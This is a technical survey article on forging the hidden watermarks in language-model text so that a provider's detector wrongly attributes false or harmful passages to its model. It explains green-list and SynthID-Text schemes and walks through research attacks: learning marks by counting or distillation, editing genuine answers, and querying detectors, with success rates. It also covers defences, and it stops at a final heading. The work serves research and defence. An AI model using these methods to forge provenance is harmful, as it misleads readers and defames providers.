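# Watermark spoofing: forging marks to falsely attribute text to an AI provider

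## What a text watermark shows and what it means to forge one

Watermark spoofing is the forging of a hidden mark that some AI companies put into the text their language models write. The mark is a slight, secret statistical pattern in the choice of words, which readers do not notice but a program called a detector can measure. The provider, the company that runs the model and holds the secret, uses the detector to judge whether a passage came from its model. A spoofer produces a passage that the model never wrote but that the detector wrongly identifies as the model's. If the passage is libel or propaganda, the provider may be blamed for it. Researchers first demonstrated the attack in 2023, on a small model. It became a practical concern in August 2026, when European law began to require providers to mark generated text.

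### How the mark gets into the text

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random according to them. Often several tokens would be suitable, and a watermark makes use of that choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather, which can continue with "overcast" or "grey" and the reader will rarely care which.

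*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which the program computes a random-looking number from the preceding token and a secret value, the watermark key. The program uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. It then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and samples the next token as usual. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. When the model has many good candidates, this makes it much more likely to pick a green one. When only one continuation makes sense, as with "Obama" after "Barack", that token's lead is too large for the bonus to change the result. The program makes a new split for each token, so the scheme does not favour any word throughout the text.

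The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at every position and counts the green tokens. Somebody who writes without knowing the lists will hit green by luck a fraction γ of the time, so a text of T tokens should contain about γT of them. The z-score expresses how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that:

z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

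If the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A detector with a threshold of z = 4 therefore needs about 75 green tokens to flag a text, and a text with 110 scores z ≈ 9.8. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability that unmarked text passes z = 4 at three in 100,000. They tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using about 500 passages of 200 tokens for each setting. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the detector caught 99.4% of the marked passages, and it never flagged more than one human text in any run. The marked passages it missed were mostly ones where the model had little choice of words, for instance because it was reproducing memorised text.

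When the z-score is high, the test rejects the hypothesis that the text was written without knowledge of the red-list rule. This doesn't show that the model wrote the text. A model running with the key could have produced it, but so could a person who has worked out part of the lists, and the test calculates the score the same way in both cases.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues recognized that an observer might work out the lists by tabulating which tokens follow which in marked text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and lists that depend on one preceding token, they estimated that recovering every list would take 2.5 billion tokens, and each further token of context multiplies that figure by 50,000. But a wide context makes the mark easier to remove by light editing, because if the lists depend on the last five tokens, changing one token scrambles the lists for the next five positions. For the simple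 version of the scheme, they recommended a context width of two or three. They also warned that a provider that opens its detector to the public has to watch for people who submit many small variants of one text. They were mainly worried about attackers removing the mark, but knowledge of the lists also helps an attacker forge it.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's SynthID-Text, which also uses a secret key but chooses tokens differently from the green-list scheme. The key and the last four tokens again determine a random-looking seed. The program then samples a batch of candidates from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them. In each round, a function derived from the seed gives every candidate a 0 or a 1, the higher scorer of each pair advances, and the last survivor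 becomes the next token. The detector averages these scores over the text, and marked text scores higher than unmarked text. With two candidates per match, the model's output probabilities stay the same when averaged over seeds, so such schemes are called "distortion-free", whereas the green-list bonus shifts those probabilities. This difference matters less for forgery than it may seem, because the evidence is still an excess of tokens that score highly under the key in a short context, and the score does not depend on who chose them.

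### What counts as spoofing

Spoofing means producing text that the provider's detector accepts as watermarked although the provider's model did not write it. This includes a genuine answer in which someone has changed a few decisive words, because the model did not write the passage in the form submitted to the detector. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the attack on such detectors, describes it as getting a detector to classify non-AI text as AI text. That description is slightly too narrow here, since a forger can also use another company's model to generate the text.

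Removal is the reverse of spoofing. Someone hides a model's involvement by rewriting genuinely marked text until the detector finds nothing. Sadasivan and colleagues also tested this by having a second model repeatedly paraphrase marked passages of 300 tokens. The detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a setting where the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts. Progress against one attack does not necessarily help against the other, and a mark that survives honest editing also tends to survive malicious editing.

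A forgery is also different from an accidental false positive. The false positive rate of three in 100,000 applies to writers who are not trying to fool anyone. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, point out that the usual guarantee covers only text produced independently of the key. They consider this too narrow because people who live among model outputs can hardly avoid contact with marked text. A forger breaks this independence on purpose, so the false positive rate does not indicate how likely the forgery is to succeed. In the example above, raising the threshold from z = 4 to z = 5 makes an accidental false positive about a hundred times rarer, but a forger who knows the lists needs only six more green tokens out of 200.

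Spoofing, as defined here, harms the provider. When a school wrongly accuses a student of using AI, the harm falls on the student, and the cause is usually a detector error rather than a forgery. But someone can also cause such an accusation deliberately. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a teacher who wants to frame a student. The detector uses no watermark and instead searches a database of everything the model has written for passages with a similar meaning. The teacher asks the model to paraphrase the student's essay, which adds the paraphrase to the database, and the detector then matches the student's original to it. In their experiments this worked every time, even though the attacker could not see the database.

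Song and Shahabi describe an even simpler version, in which the user tells the model to copy out a given text. This can put any text, such as a page of *The Hobbit*, into a provider's records. It should work poorly against a watermark, because a model that is copying has almost no choice of words through which to leave a mark.

Translation is a harder case. Suppose a person writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English. Anthropic confirms that translations carry a genuine watermark, since Claude chooses every word, but the essay's claims, including any false or defamatory ones, are the person's own. By the definition, this is not spoofing, because the provider's model wrote the passage that reaches the detector. That seems right, if uncomfortable. Somebody who wants to embarrass a provider may get a real watermark on their own ideas just by asking for a translation, and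 no improvement to the watermark would stop them. The detector's result is correct in such a case, but anyone who concludes from the mark that the model came up with the content is mistaken.

Light proofreading is different because nearly all the words remain the writer's, and the corrections may be too few for the detector to register. Song and Shahabi draw a similar line on theoretical grounds. They require that a sound system never attribute to a provider a string that somebody had fixed before the model was prompted. This rules out attributing the copied page of *The Hobbit* to the provider, but allows attributing a translation, since nobody had settled its exact wording beforehand.

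### The first demonstration

Sadasivan and colleagues attacked the green-list scheme on OPT-1.3B, with each list determined by the one preceding token. They did not have the key and used only the model's output. To keep the task manageable, they limited themselves to 181 of the most common English words, which form about 33,000 ordered pairs, compared with 2.5 billion for a full vocabulary. They queried the model one million times, counted how often each word followed each of the others, and used the counts to estimate a green list for each word. They then built a tool that showed a human writer which next words were probably green as the writer composed each sentence.

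They measured the result by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly picked marked text gets a higher detector score than a randomly picked human text, so 100% means perfect separation and 50% means the detector does no better than chance. AUROC was 99.8% before the attack and 1.3% when the forgeries served as the human texts. The forgery therefore scored higher than the genuinely marked text in almost 99 of 100 comparisons. A provider could not have fixed this by moving the threshold, because any setting that still flagged the genuine texts would also have flagged nearly all the forgeries.

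The attack was offered as a proof of concept and is limited evidence about deployed systems. The model was small, and the context was as short as possible. Words outside the 181 common ones are green only by chance, and a damaging text needs names and details that aren't among them. The writing also took human effort. However, the attacker has to make the million queries only once, and can then reuse the lists, so each further forgery requires only the writing.

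### The marks now in use

Dathathri and colleagues published the SynthID-Text watermarking method in 2024, after a live experiment on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Google was already using it in its Gemini models. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, and the European Commission says the obligation applies from 2 August 2026. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code that sets out how to comply.

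The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires signatories to put an imperceptible watermark into free-form text longer than 200 tokens, the length in the worked example above. Images and video must normally carry digitally signed metadata as well. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the watermark is the only mark the Code requires for it, and a forger has no other required mark to fake. Providers may also keep a log of outputs, but the teacher's trick would work against a log that matches text by meaning.

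According to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, Anthropic was the first major laboratory to implement the new requirement. Its mark is a version of SynthID-Text. Marked text is easy to obtain. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which the company keeps up to date, lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 as carrying the mark, in Anthropic's own products and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

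Anthropic offers the detector only as a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and selected companies that must check their own Claude output. It plans to widen access over time. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) observed in November that most people cannot test for the mark and that laboratories tightly control detectors and keys. The Code allows this restriction for free-form text, but only until better detectors exist, on the grounds that text detectors are less reliable and may mislead lay users.

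Anthropic writes that a positive result shows Claude was "likely involved" at some point, but cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The help page calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" because Claude may have worked on somebody else's material and because people may have altered or excerpted the text afterwards. The second reason covers some forgeries, but neither covers a text that Claude never touched.

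The European Commission's Code requires resistance to forgery to a degree. Signatories must assess how their marks hold up against malicious behaviour, such as "copying" and "modification attacks". They must also measure whether their systems can tell that someone has tampered with a mark "to misrepresent the origin of the content", which is close to describing spoofing. But the Code sets no passing threshold, limits the duty to what is technically feasible and lets each signatory decide which attacks are plausible.

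Some of the Code's provisions on detectors are also in tension. Signatories should protect access to detectors where uncontrolled use could compromise the mark, and the Code encourages rate limits. Yet they must give regulators, media, researchers and civil society groups free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests". They must also let users download a detection result in digitally signed form. If a forger persuaded a newspaper to check a forged text, the result would carry the provider's signature.

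A forger can produce such a text in three known ways. The first is to collect marked output, infer the watermark's rules from it and write new text that follows them. The second is to take a genuine marked answer and change the few words that determine its meaning, which doesn't require knowing the rules. The third requires access to the detector, and involves trying different tokens and keeping those that raise the score. Anthropic's restrictions hinder only the third method, because the first two require no more access than a customer has.

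## Forging a mark by learning from watermarked text

The forger in Sadasivan and colleagues' demonstration needed a million queries, a list of 181 words and a person to write the text. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) describes a way to automate this work. The forger buys ordinary access to the provider's model and uses its answers to estimate which tokens the watermark makes more likely. The forger then uses a second model, under their own control, to generate new text favouring those tokens. The forger knows which watermarking scheme the provider uses but has neither the key nor the detector.

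### Estimating the green lists by counting

Their main target was SelfHash, a later variant of the green-list scheme that researchers had considered safe from forgery. SelfHash uses a hash function to turn the candidate token and each of the three tokens before it into a number. Whether the candidate is green depends on the key, the smallest of the four numbers and the candidate's own number. Its colour therefore depends on at most one of the three preceding tokens, but the forger does not know which.

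Jovanović and his co-authors sent the marked model 30,000 prompts and collected answers of up to 800 tokens. For each token T, they counted how often it followed each combination of preceding tokens. They then gave the same prompts to the forger's own, unmarked model and counted again. If T follows a context much more often in the marked text, it is probably green there. With r as the ratio of the two frequencies, the score is

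s(T, context) = min(r, 2) / 2 if r ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

A token equally common in both collections scores 0.5, and one at least twice as common in the marked text scores 1. Scores are capped at 1 to keep a few extreme ratios from dominating.

The difficulty is sparse data. There are trillions of possible three-token contexts, and the forger will see most of them once or never. Where the counts were too small, the researchers set the score to zero. They also added scores for partial contexts, which rest on many more observations: how much the mark favours T after one particular token, whatever the other two are, and how much it favours T overall. This works against SelfHash because, if one token has the smallest hash number, the other two have no effect. To guess which token that is, the forger looks for the one whose own scores best match the scores of every pair it belongs to. The combined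 score is

s* = [s(T, all three tokens) + 0.5 · s(T, deciding token) + 0.25 · s(T, no context)] / 1.75

At each generation step, the forger multiplies s* by a constant and adds the result to the second model's logits. This is the provider's procedure with an estimate in place of the real green list.

A forger can succeed with a quite incomplete estimate, because the z-score only measures an excess of green tokens. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green, as in the earlier example. A text of 450 tokens then needs about 37 more green tokens than expected by chance to reach z = 4. A forger who places a token known to be green at one position in nine, and chooses the rest blindly, will reach that excess on average. That is why at most 24 million tokens of marked text were enough, far fewer than the 2.5 billion needed to recover every list of a simpler scheme.

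Jovanović and colleagues counted a forgery as successful only if it passed a detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1% and GPT-4 rated the text at least 6.5 out of 10 for accuracy, consistency and style. The forgeries averaged about 450 tokens. Mistral-7B wrote them, imitating the watermarks of Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 80–86% succeeded on ordinary writing prompts. The 30,000 queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, and about 10,000 gave nearly the same result. In a stricter test, at a false positive rate of one in a million, leaving out the partial contexts cut the success rate from around 80% to below 50%. Partial contexts are of little use against KGW2-Sum, a variant in which all three preceding tokens jointly determine the list, and 54–77% of forgeries against it succeeded.

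Harmful requests did not lower these rates. On a set of hand-picked dangerous questions, 83–87% of the SelfHash forgeries succeeded. The larger Llama model refused all of these questions, whereas Mistral refused 4%. The forger had queried the victim only with harmless prompts based on news text, but the learned rules also worked for harmful text. A provider therefore cannot rely on its model's refusals to prevent these forgeries. Subtracting the same scores instead of adding them can also help remove a mark.

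### Training a model to imitate the mark

A forger can also train a model to reproduce the watermark, without the counting. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, call this watermark distillation and describe two versions. The first needs the marked model's output probabilities. Training adjusts a student model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its next-token probabilities are from the marked model's, at every position in a collection of ordinary text. The two models must share a vocabulary, and an outside forger will rarely have the full probabilities.

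The second version needs only samples of watermarked text, which any customer can collect. Gu's team generated 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens each and fine-tuned the student model to predict each next token in them. The student then produced watermarked text with ordinary sampling. An attacker can use this method without knowing anything about the watermarking scheme.

How well the student learned depended heavily on the mark. Gu and colleagues measured learning by the p-value of the student's text, which is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. Unmarked text has a median p-value of 0.5. For a green-list mark with a context of one token and a bonus of δ = 2, the student trained on samples reached a median p-value of about one in a million. Halving the bonus raised it to 0.02, and widening the context to two tokens raised it to 0.1. The researchers conclude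 that marks that distort the text less take more data to learn but are still learnable. When they trained on probabilities for five times as long and with more data, the median p-value for the two-token context fell from 0.1 to 0.012.

They then simulated an attack on Llama 2-Chat, a model with 7 billion parameters that gave no harmful answers on their test. They collected watermarked answers from it, discarded the refusals and fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a much less cautious model, on the rest. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 71% of the test questions, with a median p-value of 0.002. That corresponds to z ≈ 2.9, so the typical harmful answer would have fallen short of both the threshold of z = 4 and the 0.1% setting that Jovanović's team used. These answers were also long, with a median of 593 tokens, and the median p-value rose to 0.04 for slices of 200 tokens.

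In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) combined distillation with the idea of a score. They fine-tuned a small model on 10,000 samples of marked text and compared its logits before and after training. They then averaged the differences over many contexts ending in the same tokens, which should largely cancel the effects of subject matter and leave an estimate of how the watermark shifts the logits. The forger multiplies this estimate by a constant and adds it to the logits of a model without the fine-tuning. On creative-writing prompts, the detector identified about a third of forged SynthID-Text passages as watermarked with fine-tuning alone, and at least 80% with the full method.

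### Later attacks and SynthID-Text

Two attacks from 2026 try to learn more from fewer marked texts. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the counting method to a forger who does not know which positions in the context matter. For a context of three tokens, its "adaptive stealing" builds eight sets of scores, one for each possible combination of relevant positions. At each step, it uses the set that most favors tokens that both fit the sentence and often followed the same context in the marked text. It did as well with 2,000 marked texts as Jovanović's method did with 10,000.

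Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, trained a paraphrasing model on only 100 pairs, each an ordinary text and the marked model's paraphrase of it. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. A token earned a reward if a reference model rated it more likely given the marked paraphrase than given the original. The reward was larger where many other words would also have fitted, since changing a word there is less likely to damage the meaning. A separate reward encouraged the model to preserve the meaning of the whole text.

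*MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared existing attacks under common conditions, but tested spoofing only on the green-list scheme, with 100 forgeries per setting. De-Mark was the more successful of the two spoofing attacks tested. It sends specially designed queries to the provider's model and, according to the paper, also needs the model's token scores, which is more access than the counting method requires.

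| Attack | Marked text used | Mark | Forgeries accepted | Detector's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues | 30,000 answers | SelfHash | 80–86% (Mistral-7B, writing prompts) | 0.1% |
| DITTO (An and colleagues) | 10,000 samples | Green list | 51–97% | 0.1% |
| | | SynthID-Text | 80–87% on creative writing, 1–8% on book reports | 0.1% |
| Adaptive stealing (Zhang and colleagues) | 10,000 texts | Green list | 36–48% | 1% |
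| | | SynthID-Text | 4–13% | 1% |
| | | Unbiased | 18–20% | 1% |
| RLSpoofer (Huang and colleagues), 4-billion-parameter forger | 100 pairs | Green list | 58% | Not given in main text |
| | | PF | 62% | Not given in main text |
| | | PMark | 36% | Not given in main text |
| De-Mark, as run by Li and colleagues | Live queries | Green list | 98–100% | 1% (target) |

The rates are not directly comparable. Jovanović's team and Huang's team counted only forgeries that also passed a check on quality or meaning, while the rates for DITTO and adaptive stealing include every text the detector accepted. When Li's team added a quality requirement, De-Mark's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 47–64%.

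SynthID-Text matters most in practice because it underlies the marks of both Gemini and Claude. Two of these attacks forged it some of the time. DITTO succeeded on creative-writing prompts but almost completely failed on book reports, where the detector also accepted 2–3% of text from models that had learned nothing about the mark. The paper's main text presents the method as effective across schemes and does not discuss this failure. At most 13% of adaptive stealing's forgeries passed the detector, at a setting ten times more lenient. Huang's team did not try SynthID-Text, and Li's team tested only its removal. Both successful attacks targeted open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the experiments do not show how well the attacks would work against Gemini or Claude. It seems that a forger can learn SynthID-Text under some conditions, but that none of these attacks did so reliably.

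The counting method may also be less dependable than it first appeared. Three of the later teams ran it for comparison, and none came near 80% against the green-list scheme. An and colleagues got 4–28% of its forgeries accepted at the 0.1% setting, Zhang's team 6–19% at the 1% setting, and Li's team 0–1%. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, and Zhang's forgeries were only 200 tokens long, which leaves less text in which evidence can accumulate. The strength of the mark may matter too. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) doubled the green bonus to δ = 4 for contexts of three tokens to get high success rates from the method. Li's team kept it at 2, but their forgeries also failed with a context of one token, which their main text doesn't explain. The original result probably shows what a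 well-tuned attack can do against a favourable target, rather than what a forger should expect in general.

### Marks that leave the probabilities unchanged

Counting works because the mark makes some tokens more common than they would otherwise be. It can also work against a distortion-free watermark, which leaves token frequencies unchanged only on average over keys. Providers do not normally draw a new key for every answer. While the key stays the same, schemes that derive their randomness from the context favour the same tokens each time that context recurs, and a forger who sees it often enough can detect the bias.

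The reported attacks support this, though some are more convincing than others. Besides SynthID-Text, Zhang and colleagues attacked a scheme called Unbiased, which uses the key to shift probability between tokens without changing each token's average probability. They succeeded 18–20% of the time, about half their rate against the green-list scheme but well above the 1% expected by chance.

Without a false positive rate for the detector, RLSpoofer's 62% success rate against PF, a distortion-free scheme, is weak evidence that the forger had learned the mark. Ordinary distillation with 10,000 pairs reached only 6%, but when Huang and colleagues increased RLSpoofer's training set from 100 to 200 pairs, its success against PF dropped from about 61% to 25%. A forger they trained only on SWEET, a green-list variant, also passed the PF detector 47% of the time without having seen any PF-marked text.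 This is hard to explain if success depends on learning the pattern of the PF key.

Gu's team provides a stronger case. One of the schemes they distilled, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, ignores the context and takes its randomness from a fixed secret sequence, starting at a different point for each text. After training on the 640,000 samples, the student reached a median p-value of 0.0001, the lowest their test could produce, even with all 256 starting points in use. Another distortion-free scheme, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, does depend on context. The student's median p-value for that scheme was extremely small with a context of two tokens but 0.3 with a context of four, close to the 0.5 of unmarked text. Successful forgery therefore seems to depend more on how often the forger's data repeat the same secret choice than on whether the scheme is distortion-free. The entries of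 a 256-entry sequence recur constantly, whereas most four-token contexts hardly ever do.

*Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models* (Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover the secret sequence itself. It simplified the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues to a vocabulary of two symbols. At each position, the scheme outputs 1 if the secret number is larger than the model's probability for one of the symbols, and 0 otherwise. If that probability is 0.6 and the output is 1, the secret number is above 0.6. If another sample has a probability of 0.8 at the same position and the output is 0, the number is at most 0.8. More samples narrow the interval, and the forger takes its midpoint as the estimate. An optimisation program handles samples with unknown starting points and ignores a limited number of corrupted ones.

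Forgeries made with the estimated sequence and text made with the true one both passed at p < 0.05 after about 20 symbols on OPT-125M, a very small model. The result is preliminary because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, the threshold was lenient, and the calculation requires the model's probabilities, which a customer usually does not know.

### A statistical test for forged text

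All these forgers learn from a limited collection of text, and Gloaguen and colleagues realised that this should leave a trace. A forger can deliberately choose green tokens only in contexts that the collection covered well. In rare contexts it can't tell which tokens are green, so it picks them only as often as chance allows. Forged text should therefore contain more green tokens where the wording is common than where it is unusual. The provider's own program has access to every list, so how often a phrase occurs in a forger's data doesn't affect the lists it uses.

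Their test is for a provider that holds the key and has a text its detector has already accepted. The provider starts by assuming that the text is genuine. It records whether each token is green and looks up how frequent the token and its context are in a large public collection of web text, because the forger's own data are unknown. It then computes the correlation S between colour and frequency.

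Genuine text can also show some correlation, for a reason that has nothing to do with forgery. The green bonus has little effect where only one continuation makes sense, which is often the case in common phrases such as "Barack Obama". Those phrases therefore contain fewer green tokens than the rest of the text. To allow for this, the provider gives the first 25 tokens of the suspect text to its own marked model and has it write a continuation of the same length. This continuation is certainly genuine and should be similar in topic and style. The provider computes the correlation for both texts and compares them:

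Z = (S_suspect − S_continuation) / √(1/n + 1/n′)

Here n and n′ are the numbers of tokens in the two texts. If the suspect text is genuine, Z should follow a standard normal distribution, and a value far from zero suggests forgery. At an error rate of 1%, the two correlations must differ by about 0.16 to indicate forgery when each text has 500 tokens, but only by about 0.07 when each has 3,000.

The researchers tried the test on green-list marks with contexts of one to three tokens, forged by Jovanović's counting method or by distillation from samples. With the control text and an error rate of 1%, it detected 16–62% of forgeries at 500 tokens, 37–93% at 1,000 and over 90% in every setting at 3,000. The error rate held in practice, including for genuine text that people had edited. They also report that the test works for distilled forgeries of Aaronson's scheme and the scheme by Kuditipudi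 and colleagues. A simpler version without the control text worked only for contexts of three tokens and detected fewer forgeries.

The test needs long texts, which is a serious limitation. A damaging forgery might be a single article or social media post, and at 500 tokens the test would miss many of them. A provider can pool several texts to reach 3,000 tokens, as the researchers did in their longer trials, but it first has to know that the texts come from the same source. The test also has no mathematical guarantee of catching a new kind of forger. Gloaguen's team suspects that a forger that learns the lists adaptively could avoid leaving the trace, for instance by querying the provider's model again for contexts it needs but has not seen. Despite its name, adaptive stealing does not do this, because it only chooses between scores computed from a fixed collection.

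The main texts of the papers on DITTO, adaptive stealing, RLSpoofer and MarkSec do not report trying this test on their forgeries. The test's logic implies that a forger with only 100 training pairs should know few contexts and be easy to expose. That prediction needs checking, because RLSpoofer rewards words for being likely given a marked paraphrase and keeps no explicit record of contexts. The test also detects only signs of incomplete learning. It was not designed to catch a forger who changes a few words in a genuine answer, since the provider's own program produced nearly all the green tokens in that text.

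## Forging by editing genuine text or querying the detector

A forger who starts from a genuine marked answer doesn't need to know the watermark's rules. The attacker asks the provider's model a harmless question, changes a few words to make the answer false or offensive, and publishes the result as the model's work. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, call this piggyback spoofing. The provider's program chose nearly all the tokens, so most of the evidence the detector counts is real.

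In one example, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters wrote a short biography of Alan Turing under the green-list scheme, and the text scored z = 5.98. The researchers changed Turing's birth from 1912 to 1950, his death from 1954 to 1994, his age at death from 41 to 43, his nationality from British to American, and his work in chemistry to work in musicology. These five changes made the text plainly false but left z at 5.98. In another example, three changes to a passage about early computers lowered z from 4.93 to 4.36, still above the threshold of 4.

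### How much editing a mark survives

To find the limit, Pang's team inserted offensive words at random positions in marked answers and recorded how many they could add before the detector stopped flagging the text. They tested the green-list scheme, the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, and Unigram, which uses one green list for every position. Under all three, the median text was still flagged after they added offensive tokens equal to more than 20% of its original length. An OpenAI moderation model, which estimates whether a text breaks the company's usage rules, gave the altered texts a median score above 0.8, compared with an average of about 0.01 before the attack. Randomly placed offensive words would probably not convince a reader that a model wrote them, so the experiment mainly measures how much text can be inserted before detection fails.

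A second experiment produced more believable forgeries. The researchers had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each green-list text to make it inaccurate or reverse its meaning. After editing, 94.17% of the texts scored above z = 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92 to be fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original. The attacker need not query the detector, because edits this small usually pass.

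The earlier example of a 200-token text shows why so much of the mark survives. A quarter of the vocabulary is green, each green list depends on one preceding token, and the text has 110 green tokens, which gives z ≈ 9.8. Suppose a forger inserts 40 tokens at separate places. Each new token is green only by chance. The original token after it now has a different predecessor, so its colour is also a matter of chance. That makes 80 tokens at chance level, about 20 of them green. The other 160 tokens are unaffected and should contain about 88 green ones. The edited text therefore has about 108 green tokens out of 240:

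z = (108 − 60) / √(240 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 7.2

Adding the 40 tokens as one block, such as a libellous paragraph, weakens the watermark even less, because only one original token gets a new predecessor. The z-score is still about 8.9. Replacing a single word in the original text lowers the z-score only to about 9.7.

Scattered edits weaken the watermark more when the context is wider. If each list depended on the four preceding tokens, as the seeds in SynthID-Text do, 40 evenly spread insertions would lower z to about 1.8. But replacing one word, which can be enough for a forgery, would still leave z at about 9.6.

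For Unigram, where an insertion doesn't affect the colours of its neighbours, Pang and colleagues derived a limit. If a text of l tokens has a score of z and the threshold is T, the expected score stays above the threshold as long as the number of inserted tokens s satisfies

s / l ≤ (z² − T²) / T²

With z = 9.8 and T = 4, the right-hand side is about 5. A forger could therefore add roughly 1,000 tokens to a 200-token text before the text's expected score fell to the threshold. A stronger mark would allow more added tokens.

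### The argument from robustness

Pang and colleagues conclude that the problem affects every robust watermark. Their argument has three premises:

1. A robust detector accepts, with high probability, every text within a certain edit distance of a genuine marked text. Edit distance is the number of tokens somebody would have to insert, delete or replace.
2. Some of the texts within that distance are false or harmful, because a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.
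3. The provider's model did not write those texts.

It follows that the detector accepts harmful texts that the provider's model did not write. The second premise is hard to dispute, and the third is true by the definition of spoofing. A provider can make the first premise false by making the mark sensitive to changes of meaning or by giving up robustness. Or it can accept the conclusion and claim only that its model was involved in producing the text.

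A drop in the score is an unreliable sign of tampering, because a drop from 9.8 to 9.7 is much smaller than the normal variation between genuine texts. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, tried looking for such drops with four existing marks, including SynthID-Text. With the alarm set to go off for 1% of untouched marked texts, this method caught at most 23.1% of the altered ones. The test by Gloaguen and colleagues doesn't help either, because it targets learned forgeries.

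### Tying the mark to meaning

*Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark designed to survive paraphrasing but disappear when somebody distorts the meaning. The provider first generates an unmarked answer. A separate neural network reads the whole answer and gives every token in the vocabulary a positive or negative value. The positive tokens form the green list, and the language model paraphrases the answer while favouring them. The detector runs the same network on the text it receives. If the meaning has changed, the network should produce a different green list, and the text should no longer contain an excess of green tokens.

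The researchers trained the network on about 8,200 original texts, each with 16 paraphrases and up to three distorted versions. In the distorted versions, a model had reversed the sentiment of the whole text, reversed the sentiment of its second half, or inserted hate speech. Training minimised

max(0, sim(original, distorted) − sim(original, paraphrase) + α)

where sim measures how similar the network's outputs are for two texts. The loss reaches zero when the paraphrase is closer to the original than the distorted version is, by a margin of at least α. This is called contrastive training.

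The results are AUROC scores, where 50% is no better than chance. A good defence should keep the score high for genuine text and low for forgeries. For the ordinary green-list scheme, it was 94–99% after a sentiment reversal and 99–100% after the insertion of hate speech. For the new mark, it fell to 29–38% and 19–34% after the same edits, while genuine marked text stayed at 96–99%. Honest paraphrases reached only 67–81%, so the new mark often does not survive the edits it is supposed to tolerate.

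Those figures come from marking existing text. When the system instead answered a question, which is closer to how people use a chatbot, the forgeries scored 58% for reversed sentiment and 50% for hate speech, still a large improvement on Unigram's 87% and 98% in the same test. But AUROC does not show what share of forgeries would pass at a fixed threshold, which is what a provider needs to know.

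A one-word change of fact is likely to defeat this defence. Changing Turing's birth year from 1912 to 1950 doesn't alter the sentiment or add hate speech, and the training data contained no such distortions. The network also began as a sentiment classifier for tweets. It would probably give the false biography nearly the same green list as the true one, so the detector would accept the false version as watermarked. The researchers did not test factual edits, so this is a prediction from the design.

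In *DualGuard*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) try to identify piggyback forgeries instead of erasing their marks. They trained a network to produce two watermarking rules that agree on benign text and diverge on malicious text. Every 12 tokens, the provider's program compares the two rules on the text so far, then uses the standard rule if they are similar and the adversarial rule if they are far apart.

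The detector makes the same comparison. If the rules diverge, the text looks malicious, and the detector checks whether the suspicious parts carry the adversarial mark. They should if the model wrote them itself. If somebody edited a benign answer into a malicious one, the adversarial mark should be weak, because the model chose most of the surviving tokens under the standard rule.

DualGuard's average AUROC was 93% for telling forgeries from harmless paraphrases of marked text, and 87% for telling them from malicious text that the model had written. At a 5% false alarm rate, though, it caught only 26–78% of forgeries in the first task and 38–52% in the second.

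The 93% also needs careful reading because the distance between the two rules depends only on the wording of the text, not on whether it carries a mark. The first task therefore measures how well the network detects malicious writing, and here "malicious" mostly meant negative. A sentiment classifier labelled the training data and selected the test forgeries, which GPT-4.1 had produced by rewriting whole texts in a negative tone. The AUROC hardly changed when a toxicity classifier selected the forgeries instead, but those texts were still openly hostile. The false Turing biography is as admiring as the original, so the two rules would probably agree on it and DualGuard would report it as ordinary watermarked text.

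### Giving up robustness or claiming less

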